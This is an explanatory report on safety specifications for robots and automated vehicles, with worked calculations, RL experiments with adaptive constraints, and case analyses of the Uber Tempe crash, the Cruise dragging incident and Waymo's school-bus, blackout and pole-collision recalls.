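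S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

The person approaches at speed v_h during the robot's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s. The robot moves at v_r while it reacts and covers a further distance B while it stops. C allows for how far a person can reach into the area before the sensors detect them, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer must assume the person is walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk pace.

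Say a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and travels 0.15 metres while stopping. Let C and Z add up to 0.35 metres. Then

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 1.24 metres

With a fixed assumed walking speed, the robot stops when the person is 1.24 metres away. That is too late if the person is running at 3 metres per second, which requires 1.80 metres. If the person is standing still, 0.60 metres would be enough, so stopping at 1.24 metres wastes time. Some of this waste is deliberate, because the assumed speed allows for the person starting to walk.

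A robot can recover some of the lost time without changing the assumption about people. A slower robot takes less time and distance to stop, so it can come closer. If the stopping time in the example is proportional to the robot's speed, the required distance at a robot speed of v is

S = 0.51 + 0.58 v + 0.15 v²

The robot can continue at about 0.7 metres per second when a person is 1 metre away, and at about 0.45 metres per second when the person is 0.8 metres away. It has to stop only when the person is about half a metre away. A fixed stopping distance of 1.24 metres would have stopped it at all these distances. How much production time this saves depends on how often people come that close. The system also needs sensors reliable enough to measure the distance continuously.

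### The freezing robot

A mobile robot in a crowd always has somebody near it, so it can't stop every time a person comes close. It has to predict where people will go and plan a path between them. Trautman and Krause showed in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010) how caution can make this impossible, which they called the freezing robot problem.

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide is in a corridor 4 metres wide, with a person walking towards it down the middle. The planner keeps the robot at least half a metre from the person's present position. To allow for uncertainty about where the person will go, it adds 0.4 metres to this distance for each second it looks ahead. Two seconds ahead, the forbidden area extends 1.3 metres to each side of the person and leaves a 0.7-metre gap along each wall, just wide enough for the robot. Four seconds ahead, it extends 2.1 metres to each side and fills the corridor.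 If the two will meet in four seconds, every path forward breaks the rule and the robot stops, although there is plenty of room to pass.

Better predictions help in this corridor, but Trautman and Krause argued that they are not enough in a dense crowd. Even if the robot predicted each person's path with little error, the paths might leave no gap wide enough for it. People get through such crowds by making room for each other. A planner that predicts each person separately, as if the robot weren't there, doesn't account for this. Trautman and Krause instead modelled the robot and the people jointly, so that a path could count as safe when both sides would normally give way a little.

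Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested cooperative planning on a real robot in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013). Over 488 runs, a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator. Relying on cooperation can still be unsafe, because a child or someone looking at a phone may not step aside.

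A stricter limit on collision risk would have made the corridor problem worse by enlarging the forbidden area. A looser limit would have let the robot through but also permitted paths that really are dangerous. No value of the limit will work well until the planner's model of people changes.

### Limits that adjust to conditions

If the right limit depends on conditions, a system could estimate the conditions and adjust the limit as it runs. Timofey Tomashevskiy of McMaster University tested this in three 2026 papers, each time using reinforcement learning to train cars in highway-env, a simple open-source driving simulator.

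*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) compares three versions of a car merging onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change. The first has no safety constraints, and the second has one fixed set for all conditions. The third adjusts its limits on the gap ahead, time to collision, merging gap and closing speed to current and predicted conditions. It also becomes stricter when conditions seem likely to change faster than it can adapt, and when it has used up much of its safety budget. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

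| Version | Safety violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations, and adaptive ones removed two-thirds of the rest but reduced the remaining reward by 8%. In this test, having a limit mattered far more than making it adaptive. The adaptive version's detector also read the traffic and sensor conditions directly from the simulator, an advantage a real car would not have.

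Tomashevskiy (2026) used the same merging task in a later paper, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, in which the car has to infer the conditions from what it observes at the start of each drive. The experiment added parts of the method one at a time. In the results below, conditions had a 30% chance of changing between drives. The results combine two learning algorithms, each trained with three random seeds.

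| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint adjusted to inferred conditions | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| With forecasts of future conditions | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| With forecasts and calibrated uncertainty | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Adaptation made a much bigger difference here. Adjusting the constraint to the inferred conditions cut collisions by more than half compared with the fixed constraint, without reducing the reward. The largest proportional gain came from calibration, which uses past forecasting errors to set how wide a range of conditions the car should prepare for.

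The fixed constraint kept the car farthest from other vehicles but allowed 32 times as many collisions as the full method, which let the car come closest. Ranking these systems by minimum distance would therefore put them in nearly the reverse order of safety. The full method still relies on a written formula, which defines a safe distance as a constant plus a multiple of the car's speed. The method learns to predict when the car will come closer than that.

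The size of the improvement is less certain. In the paper's detailed merging results, the collision rate averaged over all settings is 11.76% without the safety layer and 0.34% with it. The paper's summary lists those figures under highway driving and gives 14.76% and 1.88% for merging, so some results may be mislabelled. Both pairs show a large reduction. Tomashevskiy also calls for comparisons against stronger fixed constraints, since a poorly chosen fixed limit would make any adaptive one look good.

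*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), the third paper, can't settle that question because it compares its adaptive limit only with having no limit. It sets the limit for each action by dividing the remaining safety budget by the number of steps left, then lowers it further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, each action may use at most 0.1. If the car has used half the budget after 20 steps, the limit falls to 5 / 80, or about 0.06. The car replaces any action that would exceed the limit with a safer one. Across four road layouts, the average collision rate was 8.2% without the limit and 0.7% with it.

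An adjustable limit also helps only if the system keeps to it. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) examined policies that accept a target for total safety cost as an input. Depending on the task, some exceeded the target and others stayed far below it. The paper's method learns from cautious trials which target to request to get the intended behaviour.

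Tomashevskiy's experiments never varied the road's grip, so they do not test the slippery roads on which the following-distance formula has trouble. In the paper with forecasts, conditions changed only between drives, in a pattern the forecaster could learn. A car that drives from a dry road onto an icy bridge has to change its limits within seconds, possibly on a bridge it has never crossed.

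## Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023: fixed responses in two crashes

A driving system also needs rules for when something goes wrong. Uber's test cars had a rule for when a crash seemed imminent, and Cruise's robotaxis had one for after a collision. Both rules made sense in most situations. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, Uber's rule kept a car from braking hard before it hit and killed a pedestrian. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, Cruise's rule led a car to drag an injured pedestrian along the road.

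### How the car in Tempe lost track of a pedestrian

Uber was testing its own automated driving system in a Volvo. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Just before 10 pm, the car was driving north in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h, the speed limit. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. Gentle, steady braking from that point, at less than 2 m/s², would have stopped the car before it reached her.

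The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. The system labelled unknown objects "other", assigned them no goal, and treated them as stationary. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
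|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

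Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the earlier positions that showed she was moving sideways. At 3.9 seconds before impact, for example, it had only 0.3 seconds of positions. A person walks less than half a metre in that time, and the system predicted that she would travel along the lane as a car would.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer round her to the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds, the plan was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency for the first time.

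The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system could have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured speed only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers, although the company had good reason to expect them. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. Uber's cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times.

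### The last 1.2 seconds

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no alert when the second began.

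Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. This was a reasonable worry, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The investigators do not say whether unnecessary braking contributed to any of these.

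If the danger remained after one second, the system calculated whether it could avoid the crash within its limits on deceleration and jerk. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

In Tempe, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the woman. The alarm sounded, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The car had slowed by about 9 km/h by then, mostly for a planned right turn.

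When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second, 22 metres from the point of impact. To show roughly how much each limit mattered, the table estimates how fast the car would have been going at that point if it had started braking immediately. The last row uses the average deceleration that the Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road.

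| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 56 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 38 km/h |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops just short |

Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the last row is optimistic. Even so, the crash was much more avoidable than the system's calculation implied. The jerk limit made the biggest difference, because it meant braking would take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the car had left.

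The rules also interacted, so changing only one would have done little. Without the one-second delay, the system would have sounded the alarm a second earlier, but it would still have calculated that it could not stop within its limits and so would not have braked hard. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed hard braking to soften a crash, the car would have had 0.2 seconds to brake. If Uber had raised only the jerk limit, to 20 m/s³, the car still could not have stopped in time, so the system would not have braked hard.

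The one-second delay and the limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ were thresholds. The specification did not cover a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, a single object whose classification changes, or a crash that braking can soften but not prevent. In effect, the emergency rule treated a crash at 38 km/h as no better than one at 63 km/h. The repeated misclassification was a perception failure, but the specification made it worse by discarding the woman's past positions.

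The investigators described these rules in detail but did not publish the planner's cost function, so it is unclear how the planner weighed collision risk before the last 1.2 seconds.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

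The investigators also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. Uber had made this more likely. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one, partly to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

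The statement of probable cause lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes them all to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The statement does not mention the braking rules, but according to a separate finding, the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

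The operator's share of the blame is hard to separate from the specification's, because the emergency rule relied on her to brake. Holding back the brakes for a second does little harm if an alert person is already pressing the pedal. But nobody was watching the road, so the delay used up most of the time remaining before the crash.

Uber's system also switched off a possible backup, Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the crash in 17 of them, and the car hit her at less than 16 km/h in the others. Volvo assumed in these simulations that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a similar test on a track with a dummy, and the Volvo system either avoided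 the dummy or slowed the car significantly.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later. By then it had removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe. The new software kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber also returned to two operators per car, monitored their attention in real time and set up a separate safety department.

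When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres, began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, and avoided her. Better prediction may therefore have been the most valuable fix, since a car that brakes that early doesn't need an emergency rule.

Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its report is weak evidence about how often the new rules would cause needless braking at 72 km/h on busier roads.

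### San Francisco: a stop, then a pull-over

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of them set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian crossing ahead against the signal paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver then fled.

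Cruise (2024) sent California's utilities regulator the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of the incident, with an attached technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table gives Exponent's timings, measured from when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
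| −0.25 s | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

The robotaxi probably could not have avoided hitting her. It would have had to start braking by the time she landed in its lane, and Exponent concluded that a human driver would not have reacted in time either. But the robotaxi's planner had not accounted for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her, although the Nissan's predicted path and hers were consistent with a collision. Exponent counted this failure to anticipate her entering the lane as a contributing factor. Braking a little earlier might have made the impact less severe.

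After the impact, the collision detection system had to choose a response. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

The system located the impact from the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The pedestrian was lying face down, mostly too low for the relevant lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg bent towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This triggered what Cruise called an outermost lane stop, in which the car pulls over at the edge of the road. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

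The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and should have had no reason to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system did not accept its position as a proper place to stop. If the system had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

Misclassification mattered less in the Cruise crash than in Tempe. After a collision, Cruise's system treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user, so it did not need to recognise a pedestrian. The system allowed for the possibility that it had hit a person, but it misjudged where the person was.

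### Why pulling over was a sensible default

A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. According to Exponent, Cruise designed the pull-over to move a car away from active traffic. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported that San Franciscans had complained about stranded Cruise cars almost from the start of the service in 2022, and that critics had said the cars interfered with emergency vehicles. Cruise had good reason to want its cars out of traffic, but the public documents do not establish that these complaints influenced the pull-over rule.

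Pulling over was harmful in this case because a person was under the car. The location of the impact was a proxy for whether anyone was there. The road ahead is usually clear after a minor scrape along the side, but someone who has fallen beside a car can be partly underneath it.

Dragging a person is a far worse mistake than blocking a lane until help arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 10,000 times as bad. The car should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is under it or in its way is less than 1 in 10,000. The chance may be that low after a light collision with another car, but this is very unlikely just after the car has hit a possible pedestrian and lost track of where that person is.

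Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have realised there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without checking. A human driver would not have needed to know exactly where the pedestrian was to do this. The pedestrian's lower legs were visible to the robotaxi's left-hand camera throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not track them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a fault in the car.

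Cruise's specification included a suitable response, the emergency stop, but a perception error kept the system from selecting it. The specification's weakness was that it let the car move when the system had not located the person it had hit. In Tempe, Uber's system followed its emergency rule as intended, but that rule prohibited hard braking.

### What the Cruise investigations left out

Cruise hired both Exponent and Quinn Emanuel. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The redactions cover much of the account of how the car chose its response, so outsiders cannot check what the rule specified for side impacts.

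Quinn Emanuel strongly criticised Cruise's leadership for how it dealt with regulators after the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day. In most of those briefings, staff played or tried to play a video of the crash and did not mention the dragging. Cruise later acknowledged that California suspended its driverless permits partly because of this failure to disclose. These failings came later, so they cannot explain why the car pulled over.

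Neither firm examined whether Cruise's safety culture had contributed to the crash, as the NTSB did for Uber. Exponent stated that safety culture was outside the scope of its work, and Quinn Emanuel left safety processes to engineers. The Cruise case may look more like a purely technical failure partly because the published investigations did not cover organisational causes.

### What Cruise changed

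Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023. It then recalled the collision detection software on 950 vehicles and installed an update on the test cars that still had human supervisors. Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. In the recall filing, Cruise did not explain whether the update locates impacts better or makes the car less likely to move when the system's estimates are uncertain. Only the second change would help in other cases where the system gets a person's location wrong.

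Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the old software could have led to a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so the chance of at least one such collision in that distance would have been about 5% at the lower rate and about 39% at the higher rate. One crash can't establish the true rate, but it makes the lower rate less plausible.

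Cruise changed more visibly as a company than its software did. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), its chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing the recall. By then Cruise had shut down and its software was no longer running on public roads, so the main public evidence that the update worked is the company's own statement.

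## Waymo at school buses and dark traffic lights: added rules with side effects

After its collision, Cruise's robotaxi had to either stay put or move out of the way. Waymo's cars face a similar choice when stopped for a school bus, and in autumn 2025 some of them drove on when they should have waited. Children may be crossing the road, so every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

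Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to features that keep the company's cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Such features are useful when, for example, a car has stopped where a bus needs to turn. Near a school bus that was picking up or dropping off children, they could lead to this sequence:

1. The bus stops, flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm.
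2. The car slows down or stops for the bus.
3. The car's software concludes that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drives on to get out of the way, although the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

Earlier versions of the software had these features without this effect. The behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and as a result it sometimes classified cars waiting for a school bus as being in the way. Waymo doesn't explain what the new method got wrong, but it may have been too quick to predict that a stationary bus was about to pull out.

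The rule about stopping for school buses and the rule about not blocking priority vehicles conflict only when both apply.

| Bus signals on? | Car judged to be blocking? | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Waits | Waits |
| No | Yes | Moves | Moves |
| Yes | Yes | Moves | Waits |

Before the August release, the combination in the last row was presumably rare, so it hardly mattered which rule took precedence. An engineer who tested each rule separately would have found nothing wrong.

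The same thing can happen in a planner that adds up penalties. Suppose the penalty for passing the bus is 10 points, and the penalty for waiting is 12 points multiplied by the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. If the old software estimates that probability at 5%, the penalty for waiting is 0.6 points and the car waits. If the new software estimates it at 90%, the penalty for waiting is 10.8 points and the car passes the bus. The 12-point figure was too high from the start, but it had no visible effect until the predictions changed.

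Waymo's filings do not show whether engineers coded the software's actual priorities by hand or the software learned them in training. According to the recall report, the system "reasoned" that it should proceed, which could describe an ordered list of rules, a sum of penalties or a trained neural network. The form's field for the cause of the defect is blank. The case is good evidence that two sensible goals can conflict after a change elsewhere in the software, but weaker evidence against hand-written costs in particular.

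### Finding and fixing the conflict

The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 8 km/h for a school bus and then drove on. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, which opened a federal investigation in October, cites a media report of an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. NHTSA later said the Atlanta car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students getting off, and turned left around it. The recall report doesn't give the location of Waymo's first event, so the two may be the same.

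Waymo knows of no collisions related to the fault and 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). That is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Some violations probably went unrecorded, but the fault was still rare enough that ordinary test driving could easily have missed it. Tests of the new predictions in scenes with loading school buses would have been more likely to find it.

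Waymo's engineers identified the conflict in October while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved an urgent update, which reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided in December to file a recall.

After the update, staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on outranks avoiding blocking other vehicles. Waymo could instead have gone back to the old prediction method, but the conflict would have stayed in the software, and another change could have exposed it again. If the priority vehicles include ambulances, a car waiting for a school bus could now delay one. Such a delay is usually better than driving past children, and the recall report's phrase "appropriately remaining stationary" may leave room for exceptions.

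Waymo released other improvements to behaviour around school buses in the same update. Even if violations had stopped, outsiders could not have told how much the new priority contributed.

### Violations after the fix

Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that Waymo told Austin's school district by 5 November that it had updated its software to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. On 20 November the district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, replied that five more violations had occurred since then. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November.

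That explanation doesn't fit the later cases. The district had documented 19 violations when it wrote to Waymo in November. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports a total of 20 by 5 December, and Ekbatani reports 24 by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March 2026.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed.

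The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road in the early morning and late afternoon, when children ride the buses. Waymo declined. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Human drivers do perform poorly, since Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But a fair comparison requires knowing how often Waymo's cars encounter a stopped school bus, and the published totals don't include that.

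In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the recall remedy was adequate. NHTSA wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo responded that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

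The fact that most violations came after the fix doesn't by itself show that it failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the fix's rollout and the query, so violations could have become less frequent. An outsider would need the number of incidents in each period to calculate the rates, but NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned summary of the document.

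### Whether the later violations had the same cause

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

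The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and nobody crashed.

In this case, the car's first response was correct and the check undid it. The reversed priority would probably not have helped, because it keeps the car stopped only if the software treats the bus's signals as on. After the agent answered "No", the rule would not have applied.

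Investigators have not published causes for the other violations after the fix, and NHTSA's query is meant to find them. Some of these violations could involve the old conflict in a form the update didn't cover, and others could come from errors in recognising the bus or its signals.

The conflict may not explain all the earlier violations either. Atlanta's schools reported six, in a count that began in May 2025, three months before the August release. Austin's transport director said that some cars passed a bus without stopping first, but the recall describes cars that had stopped or were stopping. Waymo itself referred to an increased rate of such events, which implies that some cars were passing school buses before the software changed.

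### When many cars ask for help at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, three weeks before the agent's mistake in Austin, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before crossing. The cars had trouble during the power cut because the staff's answers came too late.

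The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

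Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. If one car waits half a minute at a junction where the traffic lights are out, it causes little trouble and may avoid a dangerous crossing. But the wait can grow when many cars request checks at once.

Suppose 300 cars are on the road and ten people answer their requests for help, taking 30 seconds on each. They can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, which produces 5 requests a minute, so somebody is nearly always free.

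Now suppose that during a power cut each car asks after every 8 minutes of driving. If answers still took only 30 seconds, the cars would send about 35 requests a minute, far more than the staff can handle. The queue therefore grows until so many cars are stuck in it that the rest send only 20 requests a minute:

cars still driving = 20 × 8 = 160

cars waiting = 300 − 160 = 140

average wait = 140 / 20 = 7 minutes

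Almost half the fleet is standing still, although each car is following the same rule as on a normal day. If each car could drive for 16 minutes between requests, the fleet would send about 18 requests a minute and the average wait would fall to around a minute or less. A moderate increase in how often cars send requests can therefore turn a short delay into a traffic jam.

Waymo has not published the real numbers. The example also leaves out how the waiting cars affect other traffic. A car stopped at a junction makes it harder for other vehicles to get through, and the confusion may prompt more cars to request help.

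Tests with one car, or with a larger fleet whose cars needed help at different times, would not have revealed this problem. A power cut makes many cars uncertain at once. In terms of cost functions, the specification left out the state of the queue. A car that treats every request for help as a 30-second delay will underestimate the cost of asking when the real delay is seven minutes.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who has criticized fixed safe distances, told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning. According to the article, driverless cars generally stop when they cannot determine how to proceed. This is safest when only a few cars stop at once. During the power cut, the city was urging residents to stay off the streets so that emergency crews could get through, and the stopped cars were themselves a hazard.

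### Telling the cars about the power cut

Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", rather than simply removing the checks. The company doesn't explain how the information helps, but it probably makes a dark signal easier to interpret.

When a car detects no light at a junction, the signal may be off, or the car may have missed a working light because of glare or a lorry in the way. Suppose that on a normal day 1 signal in 10,000 is off and the car misses 1 working signal in 10,000. The two explanations are about equally likely, so it makes sense for the car to request confirmation. If the car has data showing that half the signals in the area have lost power, the chance that the signal is off rises above 99.9%, and the car can treat the junction as a four-way stop without requesting confirmation.

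The car still has to judge whether it is safe to cross. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that weekend, so a car following the four-way-stop rule also had to notice an officer's signals. In November 2026 Waymo issued a separate recall over how its cars respond to manual traffic control (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

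Stanford CIS urged Waymo to be much more forthcoming about the traffic jams and other recent incidents. In its account of the power cut, Waymo didn't say how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, so outsiders can't judge how overloaded the staff were. Waymo also didn't say whether engineers hand-wrote the conditions for sending a request or the software learned when to send one.

The update deals with power cuts, but other events could cause a similar surge, such as a software release that makes cars less certain about something they meet on every street. To guard against that, Waymo would need enough spare staff, or cars that factor in the queue length before stopping to send a request.

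## Waymo at poles, floods and closed freeway lanes: ranking hazards

Waymo dealt with its school-bus conflict by changing which of two goals came first. Five of its other recalls, filed between June 2024 and November 2026, involve hazards that its cars failed to recognise, treated as minor or ranked below something else. The repair depends on the fault, because better perception won't help a car that already recognises a closed lane and drives in anyway. That car needs different priorities.

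### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. Waymo recalled the software and map on 672 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company explained that such a collision could happen when four things were true at once:

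1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pull-over.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs an estimate like this because it should drive over a plastic bag rather than brake hard for it.

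Suppose the penalty for stopping in the middle of the alley is 3 points, and the penalty for driving into an object equals its damage score. If the pole's score is 100, the car stops before reaching it. If the score is 1, the plan with the lowest penalty is to hit the pole while pulling over. In that case, the car has detected the pole and compared the penalties correctly, but the pole's damage score is wrong.

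A hazard's score can be too low when the system is unsure what it has detected. Say the system gives a 95% chance that an object is a cardboard tube, which scores 1, and a 5% chance that it is a pole, which scores 100. If it uses only the score of the more likely object, the result is 1 and the car drives on. If it weights both scores by their probabilities, the result is about 6 and the car stops. Waymo hasn't said whether its software made the mistake of scoring only the more likely object.

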